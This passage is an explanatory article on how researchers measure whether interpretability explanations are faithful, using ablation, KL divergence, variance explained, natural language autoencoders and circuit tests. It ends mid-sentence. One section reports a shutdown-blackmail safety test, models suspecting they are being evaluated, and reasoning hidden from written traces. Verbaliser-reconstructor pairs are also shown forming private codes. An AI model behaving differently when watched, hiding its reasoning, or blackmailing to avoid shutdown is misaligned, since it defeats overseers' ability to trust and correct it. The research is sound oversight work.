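# Measuring whether an explanation of a model's internals is faithful

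## What is being explained, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a language model predicts text well, and any rules it follows are contained in those numbers rather than written down by a person. Researchers' explanations include diagrams of which parts do what, short labels for single units, and, more recently, whole paragraphs of English about what a model represents at one moment. An explanation is faithful when it matches what the model does. An unfaithful explanation can read just as well as a faithful one, so researchers have built several kinds of measurement to tell them apart.

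### One sentence inside a language model

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their own company, Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added a second line ending in "a starving rabbit".

To do this, the model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose the list for "it" has only three and starts as [0.2, −0.1, 0.5]. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer computes something from a list and adds the result back in. If the first layer adds [0.1, 0.4, 0], the list becomes [0.3, 0.3, 0.5], and the next layer works on that. Researchers call this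 running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the list for "it" can come to include information about the carrot. Simple units called neurons process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

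An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. In the couplet, the activation of interest is at the line break after "grab it", before the model has written any of the second line. If "rabbit" already shapes the numbers there, the model has planned its rhyme, but a person can't tell whether it has by looking at [0.3, 0.3, 0.5].

### Four kinds of explanation

A circuit is a claim that certain components produce a behaviour and that the rest hardly matter to it. For the couplet, somebody might claim that three attention heads move information about the rhyme from the line break to the end of the second line. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of papers, has covered such mechanisms since 2021.

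A label is a more modest kind of explanation. It briefly describes what makes one neuron, or one feature (a combination of neurons that researchers treat as a unit), respond. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) produce such labels for single neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. One of their examples is a neuron that usually responds to "Colorado" but in rare cases responds to "tornado", so the label "Colorado" is usually right but incomplete.

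The third kind is a high-level algorithm together with a map from its variables to the model's internal states. For example, the algorithm might be "choose a rhyme word, then write a line that leads up to it", and the map might place the variable "rhyme word" in the activation at the line break. The map connects the algorithm to the model, so a researcher knows which internal state to swap for one from a different couplet, and what should then change.

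The last kind of explanation is a translation, a text in ordinary language that another model produces directly from an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce translations with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that they train together. A verbaliser turns the activation into text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. For the line break in the couplet, the text described playful children's verse and mentioned "a hopping, hungry rabbit".

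These explanations answer different questions even when they concern the same behaviour. A circuit can identify exactly which heads matter without showing what any of them represents. A translation can name the rabbit but not the components that put it there, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal the algorithms a model runs. So we can't judge whether an explanation is faithful until we have specified what it claims.

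### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which many papers had conflated. They use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to a person, and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Their example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful comes from a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations people wrote, writes a paragraph justifying it. Training makes these paragraphs resemble human explanations, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the first component made its decision.

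Pictures can mislead in the same way. Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a heat map that highlights a cat's ears in a photograph. A viewer concludes that the ears made the network answer "cat". The picture is persuasive because people would have looked at the ears themselves, and they feel that they understand the network whether or not it used the ears. Labels can mislead too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, discusses a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God". On closer inspection, such a feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

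Asking people whether an explanation is good does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need one. They also reject scoring explanations against the reasons a person would give for the correct answer, because a model's mistakes need explaining too, and the true explanation of a mistake may look nothing like a sensible reason. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

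It is less clear what should replace human judgement, because no one can observe the model's actual reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on assumptions instead. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that holds, an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's must be wrong, and a researcher can test it on behaviour alone. But the assumption is doubtful in general. One program can multiply two digits by repeated addition and another by looking up the answer in a table, and comparing their answers won't distinguish them. Morcos and Leavitt similarly argue that many internal arrangements of a network can produce identical outputs, and that whether the differences matter depends on what the researcher wants to know.

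It is therefore safer to treat fidelity as the degree to which an explanation preserves a stated property of the thing explained, such as the model's next-word predictions, the contents of one activation or the order of its internal steps. (Jacovi and Goldberg use the word more narrowly, for how well an explanation that can itself make decisions, such as a decision tree, mimics the model's decisions.) An explanation may preserve one property well and another badly. Because an explanation approximates the model, it loses information, so some input will always expose a gap. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures that show the tasks and inputs for which an explanation is faithful enough to use.

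Usefulness is also distinct from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the input words that supposedly drove a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though every highlight misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Conversely, a complete and accurate diagram of ten thousand interacting components may not help anyone.

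Some researchers now deliberately put usefulness first. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly, measuring progress by empirical feedback. This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but researchers still need to measure fidelity when someone will believe an explanation and act on it.

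### Why the difference matters in 2026

People who audit AI models are now in that position. For the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features; attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence a particular output; and activation oracles, models that answer questions about an activation. Anthropic also used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, according to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

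In one of the safety tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail him. In the run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing to suggest that it thought the scenario was a test. The NLA's text for the model's activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that text is right, the model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act outside a test, but if it is wrong, an auditor who believes it will discount the result without good reason.

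Nobody can tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. NLAs confabulate, meaning that their explanations can include fluent statements that the source does not support. For the couplet, the explanation also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. A reader can catch that error by checking the prompt, but this check doesn't work for a statement about what the model suspected. Anthropic acknowledges that such statements are harder to verify. Its researchers read for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before they fully trust a finding.

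Overseers have growing reason to rely on such readings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an overseer who reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it draws on interpretability research, among other things, in response.

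### The tools of measurement

Most tests of faithfulness combine a few basic tools. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two words can end the couplet's second line, and that the unmodified model gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.8 and "wolf" 0.2.

Ablation means replacing part of the model's computation with an uninformative value. Say one attention head writes 0.9 into the residual stream on this prompt, and 0.2 on average over many texts. A researcher can replace the 0.9 with zero, with the average, or with whatever the head wrote on an unrelated prompt, and then run the rest of the model. Suppose the two probabilities then become 0.5 each.

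KL divergence puts a number on that move. For each word, multiply the intact probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the intact and the altered probability, then add up the results:

0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

The value is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It depends on the order of comparison, and starting from the altered model gives 0.32, so a careful paper states which order it used.

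Cross-entropy loss compares the model's predictions with the actual text rather than with the intact model's predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word was "rabbit", the loss is 0.32 bits for the intact model and 1 bit after the ablation. (Many papers use natural logarithms, in which 1 bit becomes 0.69.) If the next word was "wolf" instead, the ablation improves the loss from 2.32 bits to 1, while the KL divergence stays at 0.28. Over a large body of text, such gains and losses can partly cancel, so the average loss may hide a real change in what the model does.

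Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model plans to end couplets on "rabbit", "mouse", "wolf" or "goat" equally often, identifying the planned word takes two yes-or-no questions, or 2 bits. An explanation that reveals only whether the animal is small or large answers one of those questions, so it carries 1 bit. An explanation that always reads "humorous verse about an animal" is true but carries 0 bits about which animal it is. An explanation that always swapped "mouse" and "rabbit" would be false whenever the model planned either word, but would carry as much information as a correct one, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it.

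A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the simplest version with a model of three neurons whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] when it processes text about cats. The probe scores a new activation by multiplying it by that pattern number by number and adding the results, so [0.9, 0.1, 0.4] scores 0.86 and [0.1, 0.9, 0.1] scores about 0.12. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies the first as "cat" and the second as "not cat". A high score shows that the information can be read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

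A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a learned list that may hold many thousands. For example, if the feature labeled "rabbit" is [1, 0, 0.5] and the one labeled "line ending" is [0, 1, 0], the autoencoder might approximate the activation [0.8, 0.3, 0.45] as 0.8 of the first plus 0.3 of the second. This gives [0.8, 0.3, 0.4], with an error of 0.05 in the last entry. An explanation built this way can go wrong because the label doesn't fit the feature or because the sum doesn't fit the activation. Cammarata objects to this approach in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that researchers can study the network's own neurons directly and do not need a second model to approximate the network.

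A verbaliser and reconstructor use text in place of the list of features. The verbaliser receives [0.8, 0.3, 0.45] and writes, say, "playful verse about a rabbit". The reconstructor receives only those words and returns [0.7, 0.3, 0.45]. The squared distance between the two lists is 0.01, and a smaller distance means that the reconstructor recovered more of the activation from the text.

Researchers use these tools in three kinds of test. Behaviour tests replace the model's full internals with the explanation, or with only the parts of the model that it names, and compare the outputs. Information tests measure how much of an activation's content somebody could recover from the explanation alone. Reader tests give the explanation to a person or another model and score how well that reader predicts the explained model's behaviour, a quality known as simulatability.

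## Deciding what the explanation must preserve, and against which baseline

Behaviour tests, information tests and reader tests can produce opposite results for the same explanation and all be correct, because each measures how well the explanation preserves a different property. A claim that an explanation is "90% faithful" therefore can't be checked unless it specifies the property, the set of inputs and the baseline, which is the score an empty explanation would get.

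### Two scores and their zero points

Loss recovered is the usual score for behaviour. A researcher runs the model on the same text three times: intact, with the explanation's version of an activation in place of the real one, and with an uninformative value there instead. Each run has an average cross-entropy loss, and the score is

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss with explanation) / (baseline loss − intact loss)

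A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as before, and 0 means the explanation did no better than the uninformative value. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical setup, with 1,000 held-out passages of 128 tokens and a list of zeros as the uninformative value.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares activations rather than predictions:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the activation to its rebuilt version) / (average squared distance from the activation to the mean activation)

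The definition of FVE includes a baseline, since always guessing the mean activation scores 0, but researchers must still decide what to score and how to account for the task's difficulty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before scoring it, so their FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't measure whether the text preserves an activation's length. The autoencoders in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) must predict a neighbouring stretch of text, which is harder than rebuilding the stretch they were given. The paper therefore divides each FVE by the FVE of a reference model with the same inputs and targets. A seemingly low FVE of 0.3, for example, is 75% of a reference FVE of 0.4.

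### Three explanations of one small state

A toy model shows how far the scores can diverge. Its internal state is h = (a, 3b), where a and b are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 if the first number is +1 and 0.1 if it is −1. Setting the first number to 0 makes the probability 0.5. The second number is three times as large but has no effect on the answer.

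Explanation 1 reports b. The best anyone can do with it is to rebuild the state as (0, 3b), putting the average in for the missing number, and the squared error is then always 1. The mean activation is (0, 0), and guessing it gives a squared error of 1 + 9 = 10. The FVE is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. But when the rebuilt state goes into the model, the model answers "yes" half the time whatever a was. The KL divergence from the intact model is

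0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.368 nats

Nats are the unit for natural logarithms. The mean activation leads to exactly the same predictions, so Explanation 1 recovers no behaviour. A reader who learns b can only guess the answer.

Explanation 2 gives only the value of a. The rebuilt state is (a, 0), with a squared error of 9 and an FVE of 0.10, yet the model behaves exactly as it does with the original state. A reader who knows how the model uses a can predict its answer correctly 90% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible because the model picks its answer partly at random.

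Explanation 3 also gives the value of a, but in a private code that uses "mirror" for +1 and "lantern" for −1. A reconstructor that has learned the code recovers the value perfectly, but a person who hasn't can only guess.

| What stands in for the state | FVE | Information | Behaviour recovered | KL from intact model | Untutored reader right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation (baseline) | 0 | 0 bits | 0% | 0.368 nats | 50% |
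| Explanation 1: reports b | 0.90 | 1 bit | 0% | 0.368 nats | 50% |
| Explanation 2: reports a | 0.10 | 1 bit | 100% | 0 | 90% |
| Explanation 3: a in private code | 0.10 | 1 bit | 100% | 0 | 50% |

We can't rank these explanations without first saying what they are for. FVE gives b more weight only because b accounts for more of the state's variance. If h were (a, 10b), Explanation 1 would have an FVE of 0.99, but the model's answers would all stay the same. Counting bits doesn't rank the explanations either, because each of the three carries one bit. Explanation 2 is the right one for an auditor who wants to know what the model will answer, but Explanation 1 can also be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA text can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context, and an auditor might want to know that the model holds such information even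 on a prompt where the answer doesn't depend on it.

Real models have their own version of the oversized b. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the language models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. Let w be that direction's share. If an autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, then

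unexplained share outside the direction / unexplained share overall ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

In the toy model, w is 0.9, so the factor is 10. Explanation 1 leaves 10% of the total variance unexplained, but 100% of the variance outside b. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, a factor of about 890.

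The toy example exaggerates, because a real model does use its dominant direction. The huge values there influence which tokens the attention heads attend to, and earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite found that removing the weights that produce these values can severely damage a model. An explanation should therefore preserve the direction, but the score shouldn't depend almost entirely on it. Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training their autoencoders and added it back afterwards. In the models where it dominates most, this reduced the damage from substituting the autoencoder by up to 44%.

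Explanation 3 has a real counterpart too. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained verbalisers and reconstructors together on synthetic stories and marketplace scenes whose contents he could compute exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the pairs came to rely on false wording that the reconstructor could decode. A second reconstructor, which had never seen the pair's output, exposed these codes because the false wording helped it little, while the true statements remained useful. These were small models in an artificial setting. In a released NLA, Dingeto traced the trouble mainly to specific details missing from the activation rather than to such codes.

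### How the baseline and the inputs move the score

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 when intact and 2.2 with an explanation in place. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, the explanation recovers 98% of the loss. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 3, the same explanation recovers 80%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that scores from these two baselines are not comparable, and that loss recovered does not show which part of the behaviour was lost with the error.

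Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features and substituted its output for one layer's activations. Against a zero baseline, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. They reported that figure only in a footnote, because zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a very poor explanation can score highly. They preferred to measure the compute needed to train a language model from scratch to the same loss as the modified GPT-4. This was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, which makes the autoencoder seem much less successful.

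The baseline must also match how the researcher fills in what the explanation leaves out. *Causal scrubbing*, a method from the research group Redwood Research, uses as its baseline the loss after shuffling the model's outputs so that they no longer line up with the correct answers. If the correct answers in the toy model follow the model's own probabilities, the intact loss is 0.325 nats, the loss with Explanation 1 is 0.693, and the shuffled loss is 1.204. Explanation 1 would then score (1.204 − 0.693) / (1.204 − 0.325), or 58%, although it contains nothing about the answer. It would score this high because a model that always outputs 50% has a lower loss than one that gives confident answers at random.

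Redwood's procedure avoids this because it fills the gap with the value from a different input, which gives the toy model a loss of 1.204 and a score of 0. Combining one group's baseline with another group's method of filling gaps would be a mistake. (The next section compares these replacement values.) Even when the baseline and the method match, the score can fall below 0, or exceed 100% if the altered model predicts the text better than the intact one. Redwood's researchers call the score "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treat it as an aid for comparing losses.

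They also explain why they score the average loss rather than the full range of outputs. Part of what a model does may be noise, and an explanation that had to reproduce every output would have to account for that noise. Average loss is a sensible measure for someone who wants to know why a model performs well, but less suitable for an auditor concerned with one rare and damaging answer.

The choice of inputs can matter just as much. Suppose every test prompt for the toy model has a = +1. The mean activation is then (1, 0), which produces the right behaviour, so a mean baseline leaves no loss to recover and the formula divides zero by zero. Against a zero baseline, a text that reads "a is +1" for every prompt would recover 100% of the loss while carrying no information. Explanation 1 would also recover 100%, with an FVE of 1, because the mean supplies the value it leaves out.

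An explanation can be tested on a narrow set of inputs as long as the claim about it is equally narrow. *Causal scrubbing* defines what is to be explained as the average of some quantity over a chosen set of inputs. One of its examples is a model's low loss on words that continue an earlier pattern (if B followed A before, expect B after A again). An explanation could fully account for that low loss and be no use on other text. An FVE score is also specific to the inputs it was measured on. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that an NLA for a Qwen model explains 70% of the variance on snippets of pretraining text. Anyone who wanted to use that NLA on long conversations would need to measure FVE again on those.

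### Messages that lead to the same beliefs

Explanation 3 scores well or badly depending on who reads it, so one option is to define a good translation by its effect on the reader. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) did this in *Translating Neuralese* for pairs of neural networks that learn to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one of their games, two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether the cars are sending their coordinates at every step or only announcing when they enter and leave. Ordinary translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences, but none exist for this private language, which the researchers call "neuralese". They propose that a message and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

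Let x_a be what the speaker observes, x_b what the listener observes and z the message. The listener's belief is the probability of each possible speaker situation, which follows from Bayes' rule:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The score of a phrase z′ as a translation of z is the KL divergence between the two beliefs, averaged over the situations in which speakers are likely to use the messages:

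q(z, z′) = E[ KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

The best translation is the phrase with the smallest q, and q is 0 if the beliefs always agree. A more conventional rule would be to choose whatever people say most often in the situations where the network sends z, but this can yield a common phrase that gives the listener very little information.

In the toy model, let the speaker's situation be (a, b) and the original message be the whole state, so that somebody who sees the message is certain of both values. Explanation 1 leaves two possibilities open, so it scores q = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, as does Explanation 2. Explanation 3 also scores 0.693 with a listener who knows the code, but ln 4 ≈ 1.386 with one who doesn't. The belief criterion therefore detects the private code, which FVE with the pair's own reconstructor does not. It weights a and b equally, though, unless the researcher counts only beliefs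 about a. In that case Explanation 2 scores a perfect 0 and Explanation 1 still scores 0.693.

The translation that best matches beliefs may not be the one that produces the right action. Andreas and colleagues imagine a speaker who tells a listener which of three shapes is the target. The listener then pulls a lever marked "large" or "small". The speaker's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. When the target is a large hexagon, "many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but only "few", which is false of a hexagon, guarantees that the listener pulls "large". Andreas and colleagues chose accurate beliefs because they wanted people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

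They also proved a limit on how much expected reward this choice can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs. If q is at most D, then translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that the two beliefs differ by at most √(D/2) on average in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. Swapping one belief for the other therefore changes the expected reward of a fixed action by at most that amount. The proof makes this swap twice, once to evaluate the original action under the new belief and once to evaluate the new action under the original belief, so the total loss is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

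With D = 0.005, the loss is at most 0.1. When D is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 1 and therefore uninformative. This is the case for every explanation of the full toy state, including the one that preserves all of the behaviour. The proof also covers only idealised games with one message and one action.

Andreas and colleagues took colour names and bird descriptions from existing collections and recorded 382 driving games between paid online workers, who could send messages of one to three words. In each test, a simple model fitted to stand in for a human listener picked the speaker's true target or situation from two candidates, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model agreed with real people's judgements 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving.

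With translations from the networks' messages, *Translating Neuralese* reports the following accuracy for that model listener:

| Task | Conventional rule | Belief criterion | People's own messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 45% | 57% | 77% |

The belief criterion scores higher in every comparison, by a wide margin on birds. Andreas and colleagues take the colour result to mean that the networks had found a better strategy than people use, but a three-point lead is weak evidence when the stand-in listener disagrees with real people on 17% of its judgements. On driving, the translations were only a little better than guessing. When the researchers replayed recorded human games with a network as the other driver, the belief criterion raised the average reward from 1.49 to 1.54 but did not raise the share of games completed. Two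 networks sharing a language averaged 1.93.

This kind of test also has a baseline, which is the set of wrong candidates. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) applies a similar idea to human languages, counting a translation as good if it lets a listener pick the source sentence from among distractors. A vague translation is enough when the distractors are about unrelated subjects, but when they differ from the source in one detail, the translation must preserve that detail.

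### Claims about the input, the state and the process

A measurement also needs a right answer to compare against, and for many statements in a translation nobody has one. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) sorts statements by what would make them true. A claim about the input, such as "the prompt mentions a carrot", can be settled from the conversation alone. A claim about the state, such as "this activation encodes the word 'rabbit'", can be settled from the activation. Denamganaï defines it as a statement that holds for every run of the model that could have produced that activation. A claim about the process, such as "the model chose 'rabbit' first and then wrote a line that leads up to it", concerns the whole computation.

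Only claims about the input can be checked directly against known truth, by reading the transcript. The other claims depend on what the model internally represents or intends. AI safety researchers call the problem of finding that out "eliciting latent knowledge".

Checking an explanation only against the transcript can reject statements that are faithful to the activation and accept others that are not. The word "rabbit" doesn't appear in the first line of the couplet, so a checker who marks down every statement the prompt doesn't support would reject the most interesting part of the NLA's text. A true statement about the prompt may also describe something the activation no longer holds, because a verbaliser can guess likely details from the general theme.

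Input claims are still worth testing, because there is no reason to trust a method on harder claims if it fails on these. In Denamganaï's experiment, a released NLA barely separated true accounts from close false alternatives even on input claims. But success on them would not show that reading activations adds anything, since someone with the transcript could check the same claims without access to the model's internals. Reading activations as well as the transcript can help an overseer only on questions that the transcript leaves open.

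Researchers can know the correct answer for some state claims by building the situation themselves. Dingeto filled in fixed templates, so he knew which details the model had processed when he took the activation. The activation could not contain details that came later in the text, so any that a verbaliser stated were at best guesses. Researchers don't have this certainty with models trained on ordinary text and have to rely on indirect evidence.

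Indirect evidence only partly supports NLA statements about being in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that suspicions of being tested appear in NLA text more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often after they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object to calling it a belief, because a state that registered only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. To support calling it a belief, a researcher would have to vary the formatting while keeping the evidence of a test fixed, then vary the evidence while keeping the formatting fixed.

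## Replacing parts of the model and comparing its behaviour

If a circuit really produces a behaviour, the model should still show that behaviour when the rest of its components carry no useful information. Researchers test this in four steps:

1. Collect prompts on which the model shows the behaviour, and choose a number that summarises its output.
2. Run the intact model on the prompts and record that number.
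3. Run the model again, leaving alone the components in the circuit and ablating all the others.
4. Compare the two results.

The number in step 1 is often a logit difference. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. If the logit for "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit for "John", the model gives "Mary" e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability of "John". The logit difference depends only on these two logits, so it can stay the same while both names become very unlikely. KL divergence would reflect that change because it covers all tokens, and so would the loss if one of the names was the actual next word.

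### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should write "Mary". The proposed circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

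Let F be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names, M the whole model and C the circuit. F(M) was 3.56, and the whole model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues scored the circuit in three ways.

Faithfulness is measured by |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's, so a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

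Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out relevant parts of the model. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for finding the name and needs only one of them. A circuit containing just one would be perfectly faithful. The omission would appear only when researchers disabled that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, because the model could still find the name using the other one. For a complete circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is therefore small for every set K of the circuit's components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

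Trying every K is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps, but a search that added one head at a time to K to make the gap as large as possible found a gap of 3.09, which is most of the model's original 3.56.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no parts it doesn't need. For each component v, the researchers looked for a set K of other components such that removing both v and K changes the circuit's performance much more than removing K alone. Every component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though some changed it by little more than that.

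Choosing by the faithfulness score alone would have favoured a worse circuit. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without some heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, but tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads readily showed that it was incomplete.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

An ablated component still has to send something to the rest of the model. In the toy model from the previous section, whose answer depends only on a, putting in the mean raises the loss from 0.325 nats to 0.693. Resampling instead copies a from a randomly chosen other input. Half the time the copied value happens to be right, and the loss is 0.325. The other half of the time it is the opposite of the true value, and the loss is

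0.9 × ln(1 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.083

The average is 1.204. Mean ablation leaves the model without an answer, while resampling often gives it a wrong one.

| Replacement for a | Loss in nats | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.325 | |
| Zero | 0.693 | May be far from any value the model produces |
| Mean | 0.693 | Keeps whatever is the same on all the averaged prompts |
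| Value from another input | 1.204 | Adds false information |
| Optimal constant | 0.693 | Depends on fitting a value to the task |

Zero and the mean coincide here only because a averages 0. If the model stored a as 4 or 6, the mean would be 5, and a zero could disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to losing a. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used means from prompts with the same sentence structure but three unrelated names, such as one where Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys flowers. These means remove the information about which name is right but preserve the information that a name should come next. The circuit's 87% therefore measures how well it chooses between names, since it doesn't have to compute that a name comes next.

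*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component with the optimal constant, the fixed value that gives the lowest expected loss. In the toy model, no constant can bring the loss below 0.693, because "yes" and "no" are equally common overall. Li and Janson report that searching for circuits with this method yields smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods. A badly chosen replacement can cause damage of its own, which this method avoids attributing to the component. But it gives the circuit the most favourable constants available, so its scores shouldn't be compared with scores from resampling.

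### How far circuit scores move

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that seven earlier studies all used different methods. They then retested the indirect-object circuit under different conditions.

Researchers can ablate either nodes or edges. A node is a component such as an attention head, and ablating it changes what every later component receives. An edge is the connection from one component to another, so ablating it changes only what the second component receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' description. The median score was well over 100%, which makes the circuit look much stronger than the full model.

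Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores. The order of the names affected the scores, as did the number of prompts averaged to replace the missing activations.

The order of averaging and dividing can also change the result. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that taking percentages first gave substantially higher scores, and that a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore combine prompts where the circuit's logit difference is much larger than the model's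 with prompts where it is much smaller.

Other circuits showed the same sensitivity. One came from research on where a model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With resampling, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, because the replacement values always came from an athlete in a different sport. This shows how much the score depends on the replacement values, but it doesn't refute the original finding, which was about where recall happens rather than about a complete circuit.

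Some of these choices have a right answer. A circuit made of edges should be tested on edges, and one that specifies token positions should be tested at those positions. The replacement value, however, helps define the task. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to someone who takes that behaviour as given.

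### A common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts, such as the same question with its answers reordered, which supply the replacement values. Researchers develop their methods on public data and submit the results for scoring on a private test set.

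The faithfulness score f compares the circuit with both the intact model and an empty circuit:

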